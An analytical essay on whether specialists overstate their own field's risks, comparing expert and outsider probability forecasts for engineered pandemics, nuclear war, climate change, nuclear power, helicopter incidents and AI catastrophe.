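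The specialists' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which one OpenAI model had already done by the time the results came out. If AI instead enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and hard to misuse, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

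The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that superforecasters gave similar results to the specialists. The Institute announced that the two groups together estimated a two- to fivefold increase in risk from recent AI capabilities. So the specialists' forecasts were not clearly higher than the superforecasters', either before or after the assumed advances.

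A later survey supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The overall median was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned the results of a laboratory trial. The 15 people who had predicted that trial best, ten of them superforecasters and none of them virologists, had a median of 0.18%. If specialists had given probabilities five or ten times as high as superforecasters did, this group's median would probably have been further from the overall median.

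The large biosecurity gap of 2022 may have been specific to the more extreme outcomes. In the tournament, the specialists' forecast for extinction by engineered pathogens was about 100 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to 3.8 for the death of a tenth of humanity and to 2.6 for the death of 1%. Williams reported that the specialists gave a slightly lower probability than the superforecasters, 0.85% against 1%, that natural pathogens would kill a tenth of humanity. A ratio near 1 for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths fits this pattern.

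The 2022 specialists, many of them graduate students, may instead have been more alarmed than their profession, as the organisers suspected. The 2025 survey drew on the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium of bioengineers, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than three quarters of its specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

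These participants' forecasts of very deadly epidemics give some support to the second explanation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compared their answers with the record of epidemics since 1600. Forecasters, especially specialists, thought human-caused epidemics that killed more than 100 million people were far less likely than that record implied. Righetti suggests that such a virus may be very hard to design on purpose. In 2022, by contrast, specialists had been more worried than superforecasters about a pathogen that killed 1% of humanity, or roughly 80 million people. The more representative specialists seem to have been less alarmed, at least about the worst cases. However, they had seen the historical figures before answering, and 100 million deaths is far short of extinction.

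Righetti also found that specialists and superforecasters each split into two camps on whether designs for a virus able to start an epidemic already exist, so this disagreement doesn't separate the two groups. Some participants, however, seem to have misread the question.

For biosecurity, the first premise depends heavily on a handful of forecasters from 2022, and the newer, better sample gives it little support. Nobody has asked that sample about extinction, so a gap could still exist for the outcome that matters most in ranking existential risks.

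### Whether specialists put their own hazard first

The nuclear gap could also reflect general pessimism. Perhaps the 110 specialists would have given five times the superforecasters' figures for pandemics and AI as well. Their survey didn't cover those hazards, and the biosecurity survey covered AI only as a cause of epidemics. No later survey of either profession seems to have collected forecasts on several hazards from the same people, so the 2022 tournament remains the main evidence on how these specialists rank their own hazard against others.

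The separate surveys can't be compared directly because the threshold is 100,000 deaths for an epidemic and 10 million for a nuclear war. Without accounting for that difference, biosecurity specialists might seem slightly more worried about epidemics than nuclear specialists are about war, since their annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 6% over twenty years.

The nuclear survey does contain a small test of the same idea within the field. Each specialist chose one of four conflicts based on their expertise and answered detailed questions about it. Everyone also divided 100% among the possible causes of a nuclear catastrophe, should one occur. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, general pessimism can't raise all of them and so doesn't affect the test.

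| Conflict | Median share from specialists who chose it | Median share from other specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 15% (12 people) | 10% | 1.5 |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% (15 people) | 20% | 1.4 |
| Russia and NATO | 25% (56 people) | 20% | 1.25 |
| India and Pakistan | 15% (27 people) | 15% | 1.0 |

Three of the four groups gave their own conflict a larger share, but only the Korean difference was statistically significant. The ratios are small compared with a fivefold gap. Even these differences may partly reflect how people chose their conflict, since a specialist who already thought nuclear war was most likely in Korea had a good reason to choose Korea.

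## Specialists who rate their own hazard lower than outsiders do

In the surveys so far, specialists gave their own hazard a higher probability than superforecasters did, or about the same. Climate specialists may give theirs a lower probability. Many people who work with nuclear technology or fly helicopters also rate the dangers of their work lower than the public or trainees would. If these differences are real, studying a danger doesn't always lead people to exaggerate it.

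### Climate scientists on extinction

The 2022 tournament has no forecasts of climate catastrophe or extinction. The climate specialists who advised its organisers thought the harm would come too slowly to meet the five-year definition of a catastrophe, and they considered extinction extremely unlikely. The opinions of a few advisers are not enough to calculate an own-field gap, but they point in the opposite direction from the nuclear and AI results.

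The nearest figure from outsiders is surprisingly high. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* describes a project in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters 22 climate questions. They gave a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, meaning that humanity would die out but would have survived without climate change. Ten specialists commented on the first round of forecasts, and the superforecasters could then revise them.

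If "extremely unlikely" means less than 1%, the own-field gap for climate is below 1. But the two groups may have been judging different things. A drought that starts a nuclear war would count as a necessary cause, while the advisers may have been thinking only of heat and hunger. The Good Judgment panel's 1% is also hard to reconcile with the tournament, where superforecasters gave 1% to extinction from all causes combined. Both figures could be right only if nearly every way for humanity to die out this century depended on climate change. Most of the panel saw no route to extinction, though they thought billions of deaths were possible, so their 1% may be another round number for "very unlikely".

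Some people who work on climate rank it below other hazards. A commenter on *Climate change problem profile* who had worked on climate risk for many years couldn't understand how anyone would put climate change in the same range as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. But the comment appeared on the effective altruism forum, so the ranking may reflect that community's priorities as much as climate science.

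Other scientists think their colleagues haven't studied the worst cases enough. Borenstein (2022) reports in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say* that eleven of them asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for a special report on catastrophic outcomes. They didn't claim that such outcomes were likely, but they wrote, in a passage quoted by Euronews (2022), that ignoring the worst cases is "naive risk management at best and fatally foolish at worst".

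The IPCC has said little on the subject. Its latest full assessment runs to more than 10,000 pages and uses the words "catastrophic" and "existential" sparingly, according to Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The IPCC hasn't estimated the chance of extinction, so its silence is not a finding that the chance is low, though it is sometimes taken as reassurance.

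### Why a temperature forecast is not a catastrophe forecast

Climate scientists are far from relaxed about warming itself. When *The Guardian* surveyed senior IPCC authors in 2024, 380 replied, and 77% of them expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100. Governments had agreed in Paris to keep it well below 2°C. It would be easy to read the 77% as a high estimate of catastrophe, but getting from one to the other takes a further step:

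P(catastrophe) = the sum, over all levels of warming, of P(warming) × P(catastrophe given that warming)

Climate scientists are experts on how likely a given amount of warming is. Whether that warming would cause a catastrophe depends on crops, migration, governments and wars, and a physicist who models clouds may know little more about those than an outsider does. Suppose two scientists both give an 80% chance to warming above 2.5°C and ignore anything milder. One thinks such warming would have a 1 in 50 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and the other thinks 1 in 10,000. Their probabilities of catastrophe are then 1.6% and 0.008%, a 200-fold difference that comes entirely from their views on what warming would do to people.

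Confidence about the physics doesn't settle the second term either. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC considers its estimate of climate sensitivity robust because it draws on several separate lines of evidence. In *Climate change*, another discussion on the effective altruism forum, a contributor objected to using this as support for a low probability of existential catastrophe, since sensitivity is only one part of the assessment.

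Polls of the public ask about doom without asking for a probability. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that climate change made them think "humanity is doomed". Some were probably expressing despair rather than predicting extinction. Still, it is hard to imagine most of the tournament's climate advisers agreeing, so the specialists probably worry less about extinction than these young people do.

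### Erring on the side of least drama

Critics accused climate scientists of exaggerating for attention and research money long before anyone said the same of AI specialists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, tested the accusation by comparing past projections with what had happened since. They concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", understating changes rather than exaggerating them.

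Sea level is their clearest case. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007, Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than any of the IPCC's models had simulated. Frozen ground in the far north holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, but IPCC projections left out the gases that thawing would release.

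The IPCC's 2007 report shows how caution can enter a forecast without anyone intending to play down the danger. The panel knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models predicted, but it assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant and projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. It could have used the models with a warning, offered several rough estimates, or presented its figure as a probable minimum. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

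Brysse and colleagues attribute this caution mainly to scientific culture, in which researchers value restraint and demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for dull ones. A false alarm can also damage a scientist's reputation. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and the *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview for the study that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures the IPCC published.

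Political attacks can't be the whole explanation. Geologists were similarly reluctant to believe that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry stood to gain or lose from the answer. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues preferred whichever explanation astonished them least.

The evidence for a consistent bias is weaker than the list of cases suggests. Several of the reviews that support the list use overlapping data, and most of them include sea level. Temperature projections don't fit the pattern, because the first IPCC report predicted too much warming and the next three, taken together, were about right. The 2007 sea-level range also included a caveat about what it left out, so a careful reader would not have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

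One of the cases is also weaker now. Brysse and colleagues noted that carbon dioxide emissions were following the highest scenarios, and thought this fitted the pattern of underestimation. Climate scientists have since judged the highest of the current scenarios, SSP5-8.5, implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable* quotes that judgment, along with a 2020 warning from Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters. They complained that some experts had treated an earlier version, meant to explore an unlikely future, as the likely one, an error that overstates the hazard.

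Climate scientists therefore seem to have been too cautious about ice and, in some cases, too alarming about emissions. People still disagree about which way they lean. *Credible climate planning* describes a report by five climate scientists with contrarian reputations, released by the US Department of Energy in July 2025, that drew public attention to the view that warming doesn't call for aggressive policy.

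If the caution also affects their judgments about extinction, their inflation factor is below 1 and their estimates should go up. For sea level, the projected rate divided by the observed rate is about 0.6. That ratio can't be applied to extinction, because no one has observed how often a given amount of warming destroys a civilisation, but it shows that correcting for expert bias doesn't always lower an estimate.

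### Nuclear power, chemicals and helicopters

Psychologists have compared experts' and laypeople's views of technology since the 1970s. In the best-known study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 hazards from most to least risky. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. Later researchers reported similar contrasts over radioactive waste. Laypeople also distrusted chemicals but not prescription drugs, whereas toxicologists saw the two as about equally risky.

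Slovic's study is weak evidence about how specialists rate their own hazards, because its experts did not come from one field. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) describes them as a mixed group of 15, so most were judging nuclear power as informed outsiders. The experts' estimates of deaths from various causes were closer to the true numbers than laypeople's were.

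Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. It isn't obvious which of these groups counts as the specialists, because physicists and engineers know how waste might escape from its container, while biologists know what it would do to a body. The life scientists also saw more environmental risk of every kind, so some of the difference is general pessimism.

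Scientists' views of nuclear risk also differed by employer, whatever their field. Those in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. The difference could come from who ends up in each kind of job or from the influence of the workplace.

CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 Swedish study in which Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg questioned experts in nuclear waste and ionising radiation. The experts rated every hazard connected with nuclear technology as low. But they rated the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally out of the ground, as high as the public did, so they were evidently not relaxed about radiation in general. Loyalty to their industry would explain the contrast,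 but so would knowledge of the risks, since radon is a substantial cause of lung cancer.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies of this kind and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. Most of the studies never checked whether anyone's answers were right. The expert groups also probably contained more men and more highly educated people, and sex and education are related to how risky people find things, whatever their expertise. In a later survey about the millennium computer bug, 93% of the experts were male and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople.

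Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, designed a study to meet these objections. They compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all of them Turkish men from the same military academy and aviation school. The pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. Everyone rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk). The pilots gave significantly lower ratings for five:

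| Incident | Pilots | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical failure | 30 | 50 |
| Bird strike | 30 | 46 |
| Lightning strike | 49 | 69 |
| Hydraulic failure | 49 | 60 |
| Main rotor blade failure | 60 | 77 |

Knowledge accounts for at least part of the difference. Four of the five incidents were among the least frequent, and the pilots' ratings followed the true accident frequencies more closely than the trainees' did. The pilots rated at least one incident, a broken tail rotor shaft, slightly higher than the trainees did, although that difference could be due to chance.

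Pilots with more flying hours were also more inclined to choose the risky option in hypothetical scenarios, which hints at overconfidence. The researchers couldn't match the groups on age, and pilots who found flying frightening may have left before reaching 2,000 hours. Pilots also learn from detailed accident reports, which specialists in human extinction will never have.

### Builders and warners

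These results suggest that specialists' jobs affect their risk estimates more than their subjects do. People who build or operate a technology may give low estimates of its dangers, and people whose job is to warn about it may give high ones. In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight*, Gunther Tichy (2004) similarly found that, in a large Austrian survey about future technologies, the experts who rated their own knowledge most highly were the most optimistic about those technologies. Tichy thought they were personally involved and underestimated the obstacles to putting an invention into use.

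Tichy's experts, however, were judging whether technologies would succeed, and a successful technology can still be dangerous. An engineer who expects a new virus-editing method to work quickly and cheaply may worry more about its misuse for that reason. Optimism about progress lowers estimates of danger only when the danger comes from the technology failing, as with a reactor or a helicopter.

The distinction fits some groups better than others:

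| Specialists | Main role | Their estimates compared with outsiders' |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste and radiation experts, on nuclear technology | Build or run | Below the public's |
| Experienced helicopter pilots | Run | Below trainees' for 5 of 13 incidents |
| Nuclear weapons specialists (2024) | Mostly study and warn | Above superforecasters', below the public's |
| Biosecurity specialists (2025) | Mixed | About the same as superforecasters' |
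| Climate advisers to the tournament | Study and warn | Probably below superforecasters' |

The older technology studies compared experts with the public, who also give higher figures than nuclear weapons specialists do. If the public rates most dangers highly, specialists who build a technology and specialists who warn about it will both give lower ratings than the public, so the comparison can't show whether their jobs affect their ratings. Barke and Jenkins-Smith avoid this problem by comparing scientists with one another. The comparison between advocates and officials in the 2024 nuclear survey also avoids it, and weakly supports the idea that specialists' jobs affect their ratings.

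Climate scientists are the most awkward case for this idea. Much of the IPCC's work is warning governments, yet its reports seem to have understated the rise in sea level, and the tournament's advisers thought extinction extremely unlikely. To test the idea, researchers would need to classify people as observers or warners by job description before seeing their answers, with a rule for those who do both jobs, as many AI developers do. Otherwise, researchers could reclassify climate scientists as observers to fit the results, and no result could count against the idea.

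Politics is another possible explanation. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' worry about new technologies was partly a stand-in for criticism of American society. Slovic argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that ideology and values influence scientists as well as the public, especially when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. If political views lead some people to join campaign groups and others to work in industry, the two groups will disagree about risk even if neither job changes anyone's mind.

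A survey could test this by asking people who build a technology and people who warn about it to rate the same outcome, and comparing those of similar age, sex and politics. If their answers matched, the idea would be wrong. It would also be wrong if nuclear engineers were as calm about pesticides and gene editing as about reactors, because that would make them optimists about technology in general. Following people who change jobs would show whether the work itself affects their estimates. If reactor engineers who became safety inspectors kept giving the same estimates for years, the difference between the professions would have to come from who joins them.

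## AI: the answer depends on which specialists are counted

AI research is also split between people who build the technology and people who warn about it. Surveys of "AI experts" have variously included people who publish machine-learning papers, AI safety staff, technology executives, and economists who forecast AI's effects. These groups' typical estimates of the probability of disaster differ by more than a factor of ten, so the size of the own-field gap depends on which groups are counted as specialists.

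### People who publish AI research

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they invited about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those invited, 2,778 (15%) responded.

Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Another group was asked how likely the same outcomes were to happen because humans failed to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though the broader question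 also covers all of these cases. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the change of wording was probably enough to double the figure.

Although the survey had a 15% response rate, there is good reason to doubt that the median of 5% arose because worried people were more likely to answer. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm.

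The bigger weakness is that the survey dates from 2023. AI Impacts repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ*. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, but AI researchers may well be more worried now than they were in 2023.

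### People who work on the danger

AI safety researchers give higher figures, in much smaller surveys. In 2021, the median estimate among 44 people working on long-term AI risk was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their deployers wanted. This could happen without anyone dying.

In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The question covered all causes, not only AI. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

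Some current and former employees of AI companies have also given figures in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50% but no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

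These people chose to speak, and colleagues who think the danger is negligible have less reason to do so. Estimates also change as people repeat them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a post about forecasts made by AI models, gives this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Some of the people quoted are also unsure of their own figures. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

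The machine-learning authors and the safety researchers were asked about different outcomes, which explains some of the gap between 5% and 25%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows a cleaner comparison because its forecasters answered nearly the same question as the machine-learning authors. These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals and held views common in the AI safety community. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Only 38% of the machine-learning authors gave 10% or more, so who is asked also affects the estimates.

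### A panel with mixed expertise

The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts it surveys repeatedly. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets almost the same threshold for a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, and counts a catastrophe as AI-related if AI directly causes it. The experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

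The tournament's AI specialists had given 12% by 2100. LEAP's experts gave less than half that, even after four years of fast AI progress. The panel's membership probably explains much of the difference. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) breaks down the 277 experts who answered an earlier round: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, and the breakdown has no separate category for AI safety.

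The most worried lab staff consider catastrophe much more likely than this panel does. Hubinger's probability of extinction within ten years is more than five times the median LEAP expert's probability of a far smaller disaster by 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, likewise found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

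Part of this disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. The Institute also asked the experts how likely a catastrophe by 2100 would be if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing systems that match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. A LEAP expert who became convinced that progress would be rapid might therefore end up close to the tournament's AI specialists, though still far from Hubinger, without changing their mind about how dangerous such systems are.

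A different panel gave much higher numbers for 2030, mainly because its survey counted smaller disasters as catastrophes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 international experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. That is over thirty times LEAP's 0.3%, but the MIT survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe. The headline "experts give AI a 10% chance of catastrophe" could refer to either panel's kind of catastrophe, and the two differ by a factor of several hundred in deaths.

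### The public, and the cheerful experts

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In a September 2026 poll described in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), about two thirds saw a moderate risk. Somebody who says "somewhat likely" could mean 5% or 60%, so neither poll gives a probability that can be used to calculate an own-field gap.

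In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public was less worried than the experts, with a median of 35% against 62%. The superforecasters' median was 70%, so the forecasters who gave AI extinction such a low probability in 2022 were the most pessimistic group about this smaller disaster.

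Surveys about AI in general give yet another picture. When Pew Research Center (2025) compared American AI experts with the American public, the experts were far more positive. McClean (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, gives the main results:

- 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of the public.
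- 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 51% of the public.

The public sample was 5,410 people, surveyed in August 2024. About 91% of those invited took part, though Pew Research Center's *Methodology* puts the rate at 3% after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had left it. The expert sample is harder to interpret because Pew Research Center doesn't weight the experts' answers, since nobody knows the make-up of the whole population of AI experts.

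Pew's earlier work shows how much the choice of experts matters. Mandel cites a 2023 survey by Pew and Elon University in which 37% of 305 experts were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected by 2035, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Those experts included business and policy leaders and academics as well as developers. The question also covered technology more broadly, so the reversal may not come entirely from the choice of experts.

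An AI researcher can expect AI to cure diseases and make people richer, and still think there is a one in twenty chance that it kills everyone. That researcher could tell Pew that AI's effect will be positive, because Pew asked about the likely result. The 2025 comparison therefore doesn't show that AI experts think catastrophe is unlikely. Among the machine-learning researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

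### How far the gap moves

Estimates also differed widely in a 2023 project that brought worried experts and sceptics together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% for the worried experts and 0.12% for the sceptics, a little closer together than the earlier figures.

| Specialists | Outsiders | Outcome | Own-field gap |
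|---|---|---|---|
| Worried experts, 2023 (20%) | Sceptics, 2023 (0.12%) | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | about 170 |
| Tournament's AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Extinction by 2100 | 7.9 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (5%) | Superforecasters, 2022 (2.13%) | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.3 |
| Tournament's AI experts (3%) | Public (2%) | Extinction by 2100 | 1.5 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (62%) | Superforecasters, 2026 (70%) | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 0.9 |
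| Machine-learning authors (5%) | Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk (about 50%) | Extinction or disempowerment | 0.1 |

Each of these ratios is arithmetically correct, and someone could quote any of them as the amount by which AI experts exaggerate. The largest is almost meaningless as a measure of the profession, because the organisers recruited people who were already known to disagree. The smallest has a similar problem with its outsiders, who had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk and are hardly a neutral sample. Their survey also used a slightly different question.

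The rows in between are more informative. Replacing superforecasters with the public, while keeping the same specialists and outcome, cuts the gap from 7.9 to 1.5. If the 2022 superforecasters are the outsiders both times, the gap for catastrophe falls from 5.6 with the tournament's AI specialists to 2.3 with LEAP's mixed panel. That comparison is rougher because the superforecasters may have changed their minds since 2022.

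### Do the worried specialists know more?

If the people who knew most about the hazard were also the most worried, that would be a reason to count them as the real specialists. Severin Field looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, his 2025 survey of AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and whether they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

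Familiarity was weakly associated with concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Fifteen percent of those who knew the idea agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

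Safety researchers differed sharply from everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average agreement was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the group was very small. It seems that only seven answered, because their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

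We can't tell from such a correlation whether knowledge causes worry. Suppose, for example, that 12 of the 20 researchers who know the safety arguments are worried (60%), and so are 24 of the 80 who don't (30%).

Learning could explain these numbers. Suppose 30% of all the researchers were worried at first. Twenty of the researchers then happened to take a course on AI safety, and it convinced six who had not been worried before.

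Another explanation is selection. Under this explanation, 36 researchers were worried from the start, perhaps because of films or temperament, and a third of them read up on the subject. Only an eighth of the 64 calm researchers did. This again gives 12 worried and 8 calm researchers who know the arguments, though the arguments changed nobody's mind.

An experiment can separate the two, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. This is only weak evidence against the learning explanation, because just 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage,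 and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

Grace and colleagues have a similar correlation in a far larger sample. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge, on a related question, that people may think about the subject because it worries them. On that question, about the overall effects of human-level AI, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both groups. (The paper also says that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than 10%. That can't be right if their median was 5%.)

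### Who studies the hazard itself?

Treating safety researchers as the specialists seems to assume the conclusion. People already worried about AI catastrophe are more likely to join that field, so the group's median risk estimate would be high regardless of the evidence.

Their defenders reply that nobody else studies the hazard. A typical machine-learning author works on making systems perform better, and may never have studied how one could escape human control. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as saying that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". On this view, the 5% from machine-learning authors is an estimate by educated outsiders and shouldn't be used as the specialists' figure.

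The reply is right that building AI and studying its dangers are different subjects. But the hazard is itself made up of several subjects. For the scenario that safety researchers worry about most, the estimate breaks into three parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(humans lose control, given that) × P(mass death, given both)

Machine-learning authors may be the best judges of the first term, and safety researchers of the second. The third depends on weapons, disease, infrastructure and how governments respond, and neither group has special training in these. Field found that the safety researchers he surveyed were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning ideas than his other respondents, which is a disadvantage in judging the first term. The LEAP forecasts suggest that the first term alone can change the answer by a factor of about five. No group surveyed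 so far is expert on the whole question.

The machine-learning authors who have thought a lot about the subject are a useful middle group because they have considered the danger but don't work on it for a living. If considering it were enough to produce a safety researcher's level of concern, their median estimate should be near 25% or 30%, but it is 9%. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, and thinking about a danger is not the same as studying it. Still, it suggests that most of the gap between machine-learning authors and safety researchers comes from something other than whether they have thought about the problem.

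A discount worked out for one of these groups can give implausible results for another. The tournament's AI specialists put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 5.6 times the superforecasters' figure. Dividing LEAP's 5% by 5.6 gives 0.9%, less than half the superforecasters' own 2022 estimate.

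## Why specialists might give higher numbers: selection, attention, incentives and knowledge

How much to discount a specialist's estimate depends on why it is high. Selection, attention, incentives and knowledge can each produce the same gap in a survey, so to tell them apart we have to ask what else would be true if each were the cause.

### Selection

A gap can appear without anyone being biased. Suppose people's estimates of some hazard differ by factors of ten, so that the base-10 logarithms of their estimates follow a normal curve. The typical person gives the hazard 0.01%, which has a logarithm of −4. Now suppose that the most worried 10% go to work on it and nobody else does. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so:

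specialists' average log estimate = −4 + 1.755 × spread

Spread here is the standard deviation, measured in powers of ten. With a spread of 1, about two thirds of people give answers between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the specialists' mean answer is about 0.57%, which is 57 times the typical person's figure. With a spread of 1.5, the specialists' mean is about 4.3%, or about 430 times the typical figure. These gaps appear even though none of the specialists has learned anything, reasoned badly or exaggerated. Surveys usually report medians, which would be lower, at 0.44% and 2.9%.

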